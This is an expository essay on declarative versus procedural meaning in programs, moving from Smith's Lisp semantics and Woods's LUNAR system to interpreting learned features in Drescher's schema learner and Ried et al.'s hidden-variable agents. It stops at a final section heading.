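# Meaning Without Referents in Learned Programs, and How to Interpret What a Model Has Learned

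## Two accounts of what a program's internal structures mean

A computer program works on structures inside the machine, such as numbers in memory, symbols, lists and, in a neural network, long rows of numbers that each stage of the calculation passes to the next. Programmers and researchers routinely say that such a structure means something, and they can mean this in two ways. The structure may stand for something outside itself, as an entry in a payroll file stands for an employee. An account of meaning based on what a structure stands for is called a declarative semantics, and the thing it stands for, here the employee, is its referent. Or the structure may matter because of what the program's procedures do with it, as when the same entry triggers a tax calculation and a bank transfer. An account based on that use is called a procedural semantics.

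The two accounts usually assign the same meaning to an entry in a payroll program, because a programmer decided what the entry would stand for and wrote the procedures to match. The problem is harder for programs that learn from data, because training often produces useful structures without anyone knowing what they stand for, or whether they stand for anything. Much of interpreting trained models is deciding what to say about such structures.

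### Declarative import and procedural consequence

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made the distinction precise in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* (1982). He called the two kinds of semantics "two pieces of a total story", while others at the time treated them as competitors. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, for example, had recently disputed whether procedures could supply the meanings of words.

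Smith's scheme relates the notations that people type and read, the structures inside the machine, and the things in the world. The relation Θ translates notations into internal structures. Φ, which Smith calls a structure's declarative import, connects the structure with whatever it designates, as a person's mental token for T. S. Eliot designates the poet. Ψ, which he calls its procedural consequence, connects it with the other internal structures and states that result when the machine processes it. Φ and Ψ are mnemonics for philosophy, which deals with the relation between symbols and the world, and psychology, which deals with what happens inside the head.

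His worked example is in Lisp, for decades a standard programming language of AI research. A Lisp expression puts the operation first, so that `(+ 1 2)` adds one and two. The example is slightly longer:

`(+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A))`

The inner part, which begins with `PROG`, is a short sequence of steps. `SETQ A 2` gives the variable A the value 2, and the bare `A` after it passes that value to the addition, which adds 1. In Smith's full description, the expression designates the number three, returns the numeral "3", and leaves A bound to the numeral "2", so any later step that looks up A will get 2.

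The number three is a mathematical object with no location in the machine, while the numeral "3" is a symbol that the machine can store and print. The expression's declarative import is therefore the number it designates, and its procedural consequence includes both the returned numeral and the new value of A. The plain `(+ 1 2)` also designates three and returns "3", but it leaves A unchanged. Under a theory that recorded only designations, the two expressions would be equivalent, and a programmer who relied on that theory would be wrong about A's value the next time the program used it.

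Dropping the declarative half also does damage, and Smith's later work gives the better argument for keeping it. *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) examines how Lisp's evaluator, the part of the system that processes expressions, treats designation. When an expression designates something inside the machine, the evaluator returns that thing, so Ψ(s) = Φ(s). When an expression designates something outside the machine, such as a number, the evaluator cannot return it and instead returns another expression with the same designation, so Φ(Ψ(s)) = Φ(s). A quotation mark in Lisp makes an expression designate the symbol that follows, so `'2` designates the numeral, not the number, and nobody can add one to a numeral. Yet every Lisp at the time evaluated `(+ 1 '2)` to 3. To call that a confusion, one needs an account of what `'2` designates that is independent of the evaluator's behaviour.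 Smith argued that without such an account a processor "is merely what it is", and nobody can call it correct or incoherent.

The two halves also can't be worked out separately. Xerox PARC's *Interim 3-LISP Reference Manual* (1983), which describes a dialect Smith designed, contains the expression `(+ 3 (BLOCK (SET Y 14) Y))`, where `Y` starts as 4. Someone who worked out the designation first and ignored the effect of `SET` would get seven. The machine returns 17, and the manual gives the designation as seventeen, because `SET` has already changed what `Y` refers to.

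It does not follow that use settles reference. Smith takes it as widely agreed that Ψ does not uniquely determine Φ. He compares this to logic, where a mathematical account of a formal system typically does not single out the interpretation its users intend. Suppose a toy program stores pairs of labels and has a single rule, which adds the pair (a, c) whenever (a, b) and (b, c) are stored. The labels could stand for people, with the pairs recording who is older than whom. They could equally stand for shelves, with the pairs recording which shelf hangs above which. The program runs identically under both readings, so inspecting its steps cannot favour either one.

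Smith holds that a calculator is a computer and a car is not because people take the calculator's parts to stand for numbers and operations. In the 1982 paper he admits that this position is problematic and does not defend it. In the 1984 paper he says that an account of Lisp needs all these relations, and he calls this an empirical claim about the minds of programmers. Ending the explanation there seems reasonable for Lisp, since nobody could learn the language without learning that its numerals stand for numbers, but it helps much less with a structure for which no programmer had any meaning in mind.

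### Vehicle, content and what connects them

Smith warned researchers who explain language understanding by positing a "focus" in a conversation that the program structure that tracks the topic is distinct from the topic itself. A complete account has to specify both. Philosophers would call the structure the vehicle and the topic its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the same terms for neural networks. The vehicle is the internal item that represents something, such as a pattern of numbers, and it interacts causally with other vehicles to produce the system's output. The content is the external condition that the vehicle represents, such as the language a user has written in. Which contents a model has learned to represent is therefore a separate question from which vehicles carry them.

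Neither term explains why a given vehicle has one content and not another. Philosophers have proposed several theories of content to explain this.

According to conceptual-role semantics, the meaning of an internal state lies in its relations to other states. In the usual example, a thinker who infers "P" and "Q" from "P and Q", and infers "P and Q" from "P" and "Q" separately, knows the meaning of "and", even if the word refers to no object. A conceptual role is close to what Smith calls procedural consequence, although he thought it "a little far-fetched" to call such internal relations semantical. The theory works well for logical words but less well for words for things, because symbols for different things have the same role when their subject matters have the same structure, as the ages and the shelves do.

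Teleosemantics explains what a state means partly by its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories make content depend at least partly on functions, and their proponents usually understand an item's function as what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. A state with the function of tracking dogs represents a dog even when a horse in bad light sets it off, so the state can be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, set out a well-known objection, Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being, which behaves just as the human would but has no history of selection. On the classical theory, its inner states represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this for the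 duplicate's first moment, but adds that its states can acquire content once it learns from feedback. His version matters for artificial systems because it allows training to give their states content, as evolution does for animals.

### Three situations without an identifiable referent

A researcher may find a structure that a program clearly uses but be unable to say what it stands for. This inability alone does not show what the problem is.

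The structure may have no referent. In "It is raining", the word "it" is there because English grammar requires a subject, and the question of what rains has no sensible answer. A program might similarly keep a structure only because later steps need something in that position. Researchers who look only at the program's input, though, can conclude too quickly that a structure has no referent. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) compares networks with nervous systems, which have motor and internal areas as well as sensory ones, and points out that a network's features may be aspects of its hidden computation or of its output. For example, a structure that tracks the word a model is about to produce does have a referent, but a search through properties of the input may well miss it.

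A structure with an unnamed referent stands for something real that people have no word for. An experienced baker, for example, stops kneading when the dough feels a certain way, the same way every morning, but can only explain that feel by letting someone touch the dough. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for such cases by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. They add that most research has studied concepts that people readily understand, and that the others remain underexplored.

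An undetermined referent is a different problem, because there are too many candidates. A toddler lives with one dog, Rex, and says "woof" whenever Rex comes in. The word might be Rex's name, a word for dogs, or a word for anything with fur, and nothing in the child's use of it so far shows which. Hearing whether the child says "woof" to a second dog would rule out some of these. A new word would be enough for the baker's dough, but the toddler's listeners need new evidence. For the program with the ages and the shelves, no evidence from inside the program would be enough. Barez and colleagues see a related difficulty in trained networks, where labeling a feature a "borzoi detector" may be a subjective choice and several explanations can be consistent with the same causal evidence. They consider it an open question whether to expect a single correct description at all.

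### What changes when a program learns

Xerox PARC's manual for 3-LISP says of the language's structures that "how they are treated is a function of what they mean". The expression `(+ 2 3)` yields 5 because the designers knew what it stood for and built the processor accordingly. In a trained network, how the structures are treated comes before what they mean. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People choose the architecture, the training data and the measure of error, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, billions of them in a large language model, to reduce the error.

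So no programmer chose a meaning for the structures that result. Smith's way of choosing among the interpretations that fit a program's behaviour is therefore unavailable, because it depends on the programmer's intention. An interpreter can still read a language model's inputs and outputs, which are text, and the training history is often at least partly on record. But claims about the structures between input and output have to rest on measurement.

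An activation is the set of numbers that a network computes at one layer, or stage of the calculation, for one input. A feature is a single unit in the activations, or a direction (a fixed weighted mix of the numbers), that researchers treat as one item of information. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen variable, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how the output changes.

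Barez and colleagues describe a simple case in which the evidence would be good. A unit is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else, and when researchers manipulate it, the model's output shifts towards or away from things to do with blue. The activity is evidence about what the unit stands for, and the manipulation is evidence about what the rest of the network does with it. A successful probe provides only the first kind of evidence. It shows that information is present in the activations, but that information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in what the model does next.

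"Feature" is the least settled of these terms. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use it both for a vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, and for a content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Even among vehicles, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to individual neurons, directions and components of larger circuits, and attributes this to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats a feature as a content, defining it as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. Barez and colleagues treat features as vehicles, defining them as geometric structures in the activations, but they also tie the term to human-interpretable concepts, which fits poorly with their broader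 definition of a concept. These definitions affect what researchers can report. Under the 2024 definition, nobody could find a feature that stands for nothing, or for something without a name, because the definition excludes both.

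## Question-answering programs of the 1970s, where words were procedures

In the mid-1960s, programs that answered questions in English usually turned each question into a pattern and looked for a match in a database, so each program depended on how its database stored the answers. William Woods, then a doctoral student at Harvard, developed procedural semantics so that one language system could work with many databases. He started from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who explained a sentence's meaning by its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes how he turned these conditions into procedures that a machine could run. The meaning of "Is there a flight to Washington before 8:00 A.M.?" became a procedure for finding the answer in a table of flights.

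Woods's best-known system, LUNAR, answered questions about the rocks that the Apollo 11 astronauts brought back from the moon. NASA had collected chemical analyses of the rocks in a database, but to use it a geologist had to know, for instance, that aluminium was listed as AL2O3. According to Johnson's profile of Woods, *Solving the Problem of Meaning* (1985), NASA officials wanted geologists to be able to ask the computer what they would ask a colleague.

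### From an English question to a search of the table

LUNAR worked in stages. A parser analysed the grammar of the question, a set of rules turned the result into an expression in a query language, and a retrieval program ran that expression against the database. The expressions were themselves Lisp programs, so nothing further had to happen before the machine could run them. A simple one looks like this:

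`(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))`

The quantifier `EVERY` sets how many items the program should deal with. The class to search follows the slash, and here it is the list of all samples. The restriction follows the colon and keeps only the samples that contain silicon. The action follows the semicolon. The whole expression prints the name of every sample that contains silicon.

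Woods works through a harder question in full: "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a mineral, and "modal" signals that the geologist wants its concentration in each sample as a whole. Each of LUNAR's rules pairs a pattern in the parsed sentence with a piece of query language. The rule that matches "that contain rubidium" requires a subject that is a sample, the verb "have" or "contain", and an object that is an element, an oxide or an isotope. It produces `(CONTAIN X13 (QUOTE RB))`, in which `X13` is whichever sample the program is checking and `RB` is the database's code for rubidium, which the program looks up in its dictionary. Other rules deal with the remaining phrases, and the complete result has this outline, with dots in place of the class:

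`(FOR THE X11 / ... : T ; (PRINTOUT X11))`

This has the same four parts as the silicon example, but the class now consists of nested operations that do most of the computation. The program goes through the list of samples and keeps those for which `CONTAIN` returns true. For each of them, `DATALINE` fetches the lines of the chemical table that record plagioclase for the whole sample. `UNION` pools the lines from all the samples, and `AVERAGE` computes one number from the pool. The restriction on that number is `T`, for "true", which excludes nothing, and the action prints the number.

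A procedure can be more specific than the question it came from. This one averages over measurements, so a sample with ten recorded analyses counts ten times as much as a sample with one. The English question doesn't specify whether the geologist wanted that or an average in which every sample counts equally.

Woods and his colleagues showed a preliminary version of LUNAR at a lunar science conference in January 1971, where geologists tried it out over about three days. It answered 78% of their requests correctly (Johnson puts the total at 111). Another 12% failed because of clerical slips, such as errors in the dictionary, and 10% because of serious problems in parsing or interpreting the sentence. The figures leave out comparative questions, which LUNAR couldn't yet handle, and questions about anything outside the database. The geologists also had a good idea of what such a table would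 contain, which helped. A psychology student who tried the program had to ask five questions before he found one it could process. He had asked, for example, for the average weight of "all your samples". The grammar didn't cover "all your", the table contained no weights, and Woods's team had written no procedure for possession.

### Records that people already read as rocks

No step of LUNAR's calculation involves a rock. A label such as `S10046` names a sample, and Woods defines it by a procedure that returns a pointer to an "internal object in the computer's model of the world". That object is a record, and it is about a particular rock because, before LUNAR existed, laboratories analysed the rock and people entered the results under its number.

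Woods remarks that `CONTAIN` is the name of a procedure, and that it matches the English word only by an "accident" of mnemonic design. The program would have run just as well if a programmer had named the procedure `G47`. Like the toy program that fitted both ages and shelves, LUNAR would also run unchanged if someone replaced every label, so that samples became recipes and chemical elements became ingredients.

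Another of Woods's examples, the question "Does every sample contain silicon?", shows that an answer based on the records can differ from one about the rocks. A program could check whether the table records silicon for each sample, as LUNAR normally did. It could also infer the answer from a general statement that every sample contains some amount of each element. If no laboratory had ever tested one of the samples for silicon, the check would produce "no" and the inference "yes". A geologist asking about the rocks would want the inferred answer, while one asking what the laboratories had found would want the answer from the table. Running the procedures doesn't determine whether "contain" is about what is in the rocks or what the laboratories found.

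In one of Woods's systems, though, the referents were inside the machine. To show that his method didn't depend on the design of a database, he applied it to the grammar that his own parser used. This grammar is a network of states connected by arcs, and a user could ask how many arcs leave a given state. To answer, a procedure counts the arcs themselves, whereas LUNAR counts records of things outside the machine. Users could also ask how many paths connect two states. The grammar doesn't store paths, so a procedure constructs them one by one as it needs them.

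SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an intermediate case. It took orders and questions about a simulated scene, drawn on a television screen, of a toy robot arm and a table with blocks, pyramids and a box. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes how the program stored the state of the scene as simple facts, such as that `B1` is a block and that it is red, and much of its knowledge of language and of blocks as procedures. In the paper's sample dialogue, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. The program uses this one definition both to report that the scene contains no steeples and, on command, to build one, which shows the appeal of procedural semantics.

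A lunar rock has a weight even if the table omits it, but SHRDLU's blocks had only the properties that Winograd gave them. So when the user claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program could check its complete record of positions and answer that there had been only four. But nothing in the simulated scene made a block anyone's property, so the program accepted what the user said about owning things and drew conclusions from it. "Left of" corresponded to positions in the scene, while "own" was connected only to other statements. People could take "own" to mean ownership because they already knew the English word.

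### Fodor's attack and the replies

In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), Jerry Fodor attacked the idea that such procedures explain meaning. His main argument is that they only translate symbols into other symbols. LUNAR turns English into a query, which the machine carries out as a long series of its own basic instructions. However many steps a programmer adds, none of them connects a symbol to the thing in the world it stands for.

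At least one builder of such programs accepted the argument. Winograd (1978), in *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies*, distinguished the question of how symbols relate to the world from that of how to organise them so that a program can use language. He agreed with Fodor that answering the second question doesn't answer the first. A question-answering program is only one more thing that needs a theory of meaning. But Winograd didn't think the work had to wait for that theory, since technical progress didn't seem to depend on it. He also repeated the philosopher David Lewis's remark that translating English into "Markerese" does no more to explain meaning than translating it into French. Markerese was Lewis's name for the notation of a semantic theory that Fodor and Jerrold Katz had devised in the 1960s, so others had already made Fodor's objection to his own theory.

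Woods had conceded much of this before Fodor wrote. Johnson quotes him as saying that a computer without eyes and ears will always be "talking about things which it does not know anything about". Woods compared it to a person blind from birth who hears that X is green and that Y is the same colour, and concludes that Y is green. But this comparison also helps Woods, because the blind person's word "green" does refer to green. She learned it from people who use it for things they can see. LUNAR's `RB` similarly gets its reference to rubidium from people. Fodor's argument shows that the procedures don't create that reference, but not that it is missing.

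Fodor also could not object to computation as such, since he believed that minds compute. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes his 1980 view that mental processes have access only to formal, nonsemantic properties of mental representations. If so, a thinker's mental processes have no more access to meaning than LUNAR's processes do, and something else must connect the representations with the world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that Fodor said plenty about what would not supply this connection but for years did not say what would. According to Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Fodor eventually answered in a 1987 book that the connection is a causal link between a representation and the property it denotes, whatever the representation's role among other representations. LUNAR's table has such a link, from the rubidium in a rock through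 laboratory instruments to the entries under `RB`, although scientists and typists had to maintain every part of it.

Fodor also accused procedural semantics of verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. One problem with the doctrine is that a check can give the wrong answer. Suppose a laboratory contaminated a sample, and the table lists rubidium for a rock that has none. LUNAR's procedure for "contain" would return true. If that procedure were the whole meaning of the sentence, the sentence would be true, and nobody could say that the table was mistaken. The doctrine also implies that a better instrument would change what "rubidium" means, whereas a chemist would say that it measures the same element more accurately.

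Woods's early formulation invites the charge, because he called the procedures the "ultimate definition" of what expressions in his query language mean. LUNAR could use a noun only if it had a procedure for listing everything the noun applies to, and a command only if it could carry it out. In 1978 Woods wrote that these requirements were too strict for a general theory of meaning. In his view, knowing what a noun means takes only a procedure for recognising a member of the class, and knowing what a command means takes only a procedure for recognising that someone has carried it out. A person can therefore understand "hold your breath for ten minutes" without being able to do it. Woods took up the theoretical case again in *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning* (1981).

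If meanings are abstract procedures of this sort, which nobody may be able to run, the fact that people understand orders they can't follow is no longer an objection. The contaminated sample is still a problem, because any procedure a person or machine actually has for recognising rubidium will sometimes give the wrong result. One could define the meaning as an ideal procedure that is never wrong, but this is hard to distinguish from the truth conditions that Woods took from Carnap. One would also have to explain how a program with a fallible procedure comes to have the ideal one as its meaning.

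Patrick Suppes's *Procedural Semantics* (1980) holds that the meaning of a word is a procedure and that, in its finest detail, this meaning is private to each individual. Suppes accepts this privacy, which many would take as a refutation. People can still communicate, he argues, because different procedures may give the same results. He compares two programs, one of 500 lines and one of 550, that take different times to run but compute the same output for every input in a given range. Two botanists may likewise have different tests for whether a flower is a hybrid, and abstracting from their tests gives the property of being a hybrid. On this account, reference is derived from procedures and doesn't have to exist before them. Suppes admits that there is no precise theory of how the abstraction works. His examples raise two further difficulties. If both botanists' tests misclassify the same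 flower, abstracting from the tests will preserve the mistake. And two programs that agree over the given range of inputs may disagree outside it, in which case their results within the range don't determine which property either one computes.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird replied to Fodor in 1978, in the same journal that had published the attack. According to Dennett, he accused Fodor of inventing a straw man and demolishing it. Dennett, who disagreed with Fodor in most of these disputes, thought Johnson-Laird had defended the charge amply. Fodor answered in a three-page note, *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). In LUNAR's case the charge seems half right. Woods designed the query language so that a program could run its expressions or treat them as statements and reason from them, and he never needed the procedures to connect those expressions to the rocks. But Woods himself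 used the phrase "ultimate definition," so Fodor had to invent little of the view he attacked.

The computational linguist Yorick Wilks rejected the demand for a link between each symbol and its object. In *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, a later reply to Fodor and Ernest Lepore, he argues that meaning lies in how whole structures relate to each other and to the world as a whole, and adds that systems built this way have proved useful in practice. Practical success settles only the question that Winograd had already set apart, since LUNAR would work equally well if we read it as a program about recipes. The relation to the world as a whole is a better reply, because comparing the table with actual recipes would rule out that reading, but the comparison requires going outside the program.

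### When nobody supplies the reading

LUNAR's builders could leave reference out of their procedures because NASA's records already supplied it. A learned structure has no such records, which makes the argument from translation harder to avoid. An interpreter who traces how an activation in a network affects the next layer, and eventually the output, has described a procedure, but by Fodor's argument she hasn't yet said what the activation stands for. Johnson-Laird's defence also helps her less than it helped Woods. LUNAR's builders didn't have to believe that procedures settle reference, but an interpreter who assigns a referent to a learned structure purely from its effects does.

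The argument does not undermine evidence about how a structure is connected with things outside the network. The structure may still get its referent from what causes it, as Fodor later proposed, or from what training selected it to track, as teleosemantics holds. And if the structure is about the network's own computation, its referent is inside the machine, just as the questions about Woods's grammar were about the parser's own states and arcs.

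The charge of verificationism can also apply, in a different form, to interpretations of learned models. A researcher might find a unit in an image classifier that is active for nearly all pictures of dogs and a few pictures of wolves. If she decides that the unit stands for whatever activates it, the unit can never be wrong, and she has repeated the mistake of letting LUNAR's table define what is in the rocks. A sceptic could check LUNAR's table by retesting the rock. But more pictures of the same kind won't help the researcher choose between "a dog detector that sometimes errs" and "a reliable detector of dogs and certain wolves", because both describe the same activity.

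Fodor and Dennett argued about a natural case of this problem, the cells in a frog's eye that respond to passing insects and trigger its tongue. Biologists may say that the cells detect flies. Fodor objected that natural selection gives no reason to prefer this description to "little ambient black things", and he counted that against any theory that derives content from function. Dennett accepts that function leaves some indeterminacy, but denies that any further fact settles what the frog's state is about. He adds that we can still separate large classes of errors from proper functioning by considering what helps or harms the animal. For example, flies feed the frog and black pellets don't, so there is good reason to call snapping at a pellet a mistake.

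In a trained network, reducing error during training could play the role that food plays for the frog. If the training pictures included wolves, and the network lost accuracy whenever it treated one as a dog, that would be a reason to call the unit's response to wolves a mistake. If the training pictures included no wolves, both descriptions of the unit explain its usefulness equally well, and on Dennett's view there may be nothing more to find out.

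## Learning agents that invent variables for what they cannot observe

LUNAR's `RB` meant rubidium because chemists and typists had given it that meaning. Two learning programs, one from 1989 and one from 2019, created internal variables for which nobody had chosen a meaning. Both learned in small simulated worlds, so someone interpreting a variable can compare what it did with what was in the world.

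Gary Drescher wrote the earlier program as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He wanted to model how infants come to understand the world. He followed the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct even basic concepts, such as the idea that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Drescher sketched a design in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.*, reported a working program in his thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), and published a book of the same name in 1991. Ramstad rebuilt most of the program and described it in detail in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993).

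### Schemas and their statistics

Drescher's program controls a simulated robot on a seven-by-seven grid. The robot has a fixed body, a hand that can reach nine squares, and a field of view five squares wide. Its ten basic actions move the hand or the gaze one square in any of four directions, close the hand, or open it. About 140 on-off signals indicate, for example, where the hand is, whether something is touching its left side, and what is visible near the centre of the gaze. The world contains two objects, one within reach. Every 200 time steps or so, an object moves to the next of its four home squares. The signals' names, such as `tactl` for a touch on the left of the hand, are only for human readers. The program starts with no information about which signals are related to which actions.

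The program stores what it learns as schemas. Each schema has a context, an action and a result, and predicts that taking the action in that context will produce the result. For example, `tactl/grasp/hgr` predicts that if something is touching the left of the hand, closing the hand will leave it holding something. The schema is only a prediction, not an instruction to grasp, and the program records how often the prediction comes true.

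The program starts with ten empty schemas, one for each action, and fills them in by comparing frequencies, which Drescher calls marginal attribution. The hand ends up holding something far more often after `grasp` than after other actions, so the program creates `/grasp/hgr`, with no context. This prediction often fails because there is often nothing to grasp. The program then looks for signals that were on before the successes and off before the failures. It finds `tactl` and creates the more specific schema, with `tactl` as its context.

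### An item for an object out of view

Marginal attribution can only find conditions that some signal already registers. Call one of the hand's positions A and the square immediately to its left B. Moving the hand to A produces a touch on the left if the reachable object is on B, but not if it is on another of its home squares. Drescher writes the schema that predicts this touch as `/hp23/tactl`, where `hp23` stands for whatever series of moves brings the hand to A. If the hand and the gaze are elsewhere beforehand, all 140 signals can be identical in the two cases, so no context made from them would make the schema reliable.

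The failures have a pattern, though. The object is on B about a quarter of the time, so the schema succeeds about a quarter of the time. But if it has just succeeded, the object is probably still there. The object moves once every 200 steps on average, so the chance that it leaves within the next ten steps is only about 5%. The program therefore also records how often a schema succeeds when it succeeded the last time. When a schema is unreliable overall but usually succeeds again after a success, the program creates a synthetic item for it, a new variable that Drescher writes as `[/hp23/tactl]`. He designed the item to be on whenever the schema would succeed if the program tried it. Other schemas can then use the item in their contexts and results, just as they use sensory signals. Later researchers built models whose states consist entirely of predictions.

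Since no sense organ sets a synthetic item, the program needs rules for doing so:

| Event | New state of the item |
|---|---|
| The program tries the schema | On if the result follows, off if it doesn't |
| A reliable, more specific version of the schema fits the present situation | On |
| Some signal is in a state that has strongly gone with the schema's failure | Off |
| The program carries out another reliable schema that has the item in its result | Whatever that schema predicts |
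| The item has kept its state for as long as it usually does, with no new evidence | Unknown |

A direct trial takes priority over indirect evidence. If a more specific version of the schema conflicts with another schema's prediction about the item, the item becomes unknown, and any context that includes it is not satisfied.

Suppose the hand moves to A and touches the object. The item turns on. When the hand withdraws and the gaze turns away, no signal registers the object, but the item stays on. If the program now needs something to touch, it can send the hand back to A with a good chance of success. If the object has moved, the item is wrong, and it may stay wrong until the hand tries again or the usual duration runs out.

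For this item, the program stored only a state (on, off or unknown) and a link to one schema, which contains a hand movement and a touch. It stored no term for an object or for the square B. Yet anyone who watched the grid and the item side by side would soon describe the item as "there is an object on B". Ramstad also describes it as indicating that there is a palpable object at that position.

The item can be wrong because its correctness depends on what would happen if the hand moved to A, not on the evidence that turned it on. But Drescher set this standard when he designed synthetic items, and the program only determined where it needed such an item.

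### What Drescher's program learned

The program connected touch with sight. It built a second synthetic item, `[/vp23/fovl03]`, which is on when turning the gaze in a certain direction would reveal a certain visual detail. It then built the schema `[/vp23/fovl03]/hp23/tactl`, which predicts that if looking would reveal the detail, reaching will produce a touch. Because this schema is a more specific version of `/hp23/tactl`, the rules allow it to turn on the touch item before the hand reaches. The program also built a schema that leads from touch to sight.

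Most of these items concern an object at a place, so when the object moves, one item should turn off and another turn on. Some come closer to tracking a particular object. For example, `[/text0/hp23]` is on when seeking a certain texture would bring the hand to A. If only one object has that texture, the item in effect records whether that object is at A.

Drescher ran the program on a parallel computer with over four thousand processors, and memory limited how much it could learn. By the end of the run described in his book, the program had built about 7,400 schemas. It had learned to grasp things and to move its hand and gaze from one position to the next, and it had built 55 of the 80 possible schemas for how an image shifts when the gaze moves. It had only begun to learn the exceptions, for example that the gaze can't move left when it is at its left limit. It also built few schemas for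 how the sight of its own hand shifts in the coarse part of its vision, where the signals don't distinguish a hand from any other object.

Ramstad ran his version twenty times on an ordinary workstation. He sorted Drescher's findings into 22 categories, could test twelve of them, and reproduced eleven. In nine of the runs, his program also learned something Drescher had not reported, a schema for closing the hand that required the hand to be open first. That requirement makes sense because in Ramstad's world a closed hand opens by itself after three steps, even if the program has just tried to close it again.

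The other ten categories, which include all of Drescher's findings about synthetic items, needed actions made up of several moves, and Ramstad had not finished implementing such actions. The evidence that these items began to track objects therefore comes from Drescher's own runs. According to Ramstad, Drescher did not analyse how well the program reached its goals, so it is unclear how much the items helped the program.

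*The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) calls the schema's sequence of context, action and result a common design pattern in later systems of this kind. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) counts the schema mechanism among the central concepts of AI research inspired by Piaget, but adds that it is easy to implement only in symbolic architectures. This limits how much the mechanism helps in interpreting neural networks, because activations aren't linked to schemas that a researcher can look up, as synthetic items are.

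### Twenty-seven objects and three hidden properties

Drescher's robot lacked information, because its signals often did not show where the object was. A learner can also have all the information it needs but no useful way of organising it. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) examines this situation. The agent is given 27 objects, identified only by the numbers 1 to 27, and there are six experiments, each with three possible outcomes. In every round the agent gets a random object, predicts the outcome of one experiment, and earns a reward if it is right.

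The agent cannot observe the objects' mass, charge and size. Each of these properties has three possible values, and each determines the outcomes of two experiments. An object's mass, for instance, determines how far it stretches a spring and how it moves when something hits it. Since an object's number identifies it completely, an agent could do well by memorising 162 answers, without any notion of mass.

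The simplest agents do just that. Their memory has two layers, with connections running directly from the objects to the predictions. Ried and colleagues compared them with agents that had nine additional nodes in between, none with an assigned meaning. Every path from an object to a prediction passes through one of these nodes. The agent chooses its path at random, moving from node i to node j with probability

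P(j | i) = h_ij / Σ_k h_ik

where h_ij is the strength of the connection from i to j, and the sum runs over all the connections that leave i. All strengths start at 1, so an object initially leads to each middle node with probability 1/9. A correct prediction strengthens the two connections that produced it. If a reward adds 1 to a connection's strength, the probability of taking it again rises from 1/9 to 2/10. All strengths also decay slowly back towards 1, and a "boredom" rule stops the agent from repeating a prediction it has already mastered.

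There are fewer middle nodes than objects, so objects have to share them. Sharing works well when objects that lead to the same node also give the same results in some experiments. After five million rounds, the nodes work roughly as labels such as "heavy" or "small".

To decide whether an agent has found a variable, Ried and colleagues look for a group of middle nodes such that each object connects strongly to exactly one node in the group. They expect this pattern because an object has only one value of a variable such as mass. They also work backwards from the predictions. If the nodes that lead to the three outcomes of the spring experiment also lead to the three outcomes of the hitting experiment, both experiments depend on the same variable.

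In the one agent described in detail, working backwards gives three groups of three nodes, one for each pair of experiments. The analysis that starts from the objects clearly identifies only two of these groups. Across twenty agents, working backwards gives an average of 3.00 variables, with an average of 2.05 experiments and 2.73 values per variable. The correct numbers are three, two and three.

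This argument requires each property to affect more than one experiment. If mass affected only the spring, the nodes for mass would just be copies of the three spring readings, and there would be no reason to assume an unobserved property that explains the readings.

The labels also helped the agents predict results they had never had feedback on. Ried and colleagues withheld feedback on one combination of object and experiment, and then tested the agents on it. The two-layer agents were right one time in three, which is chance level, while the three-layer agents were right 69% of the time (± 25%). For example, suppose an agent has never had feedback on how far object 2 stretches the spring. Feedback from the hitting experiment may still have connected object 2 to the node for heavy things, and feedback on other heavy objects may have connected that node to a long stretch. The agent will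 then predict a long stretch for object 2. However, the three-layer agents learned very slowly. They had five million rounds of training to reach about 90% correct predictions, while the two-layer agents needed only ten thousand.

Ried and colleagues conclude that forming variables helps an agent to generalise. Their comparison supports this less than it seems to, because the two-layer agents had no way of using one experiment to predict another and so could not have beaten chance. Since the results varied by ± 25%, it would have been more informative to check whether the three-layer agents with the clearest groups of nodes also made the best predictions. Ried and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often generalise without easily identifiable concepts. Researchers have since found many readable features in such networks, so the concepts may have been hard to identify partly because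 the tools were lacking.

The researchers also helped the agents by giving them nine middle nodes, knowing that there were three variables with three values each. In preliminary tests, agents with fewer nodes had serious difficulty forming variables, while extra nodes slowed learning only slightly.

### When an invented variable has a referent

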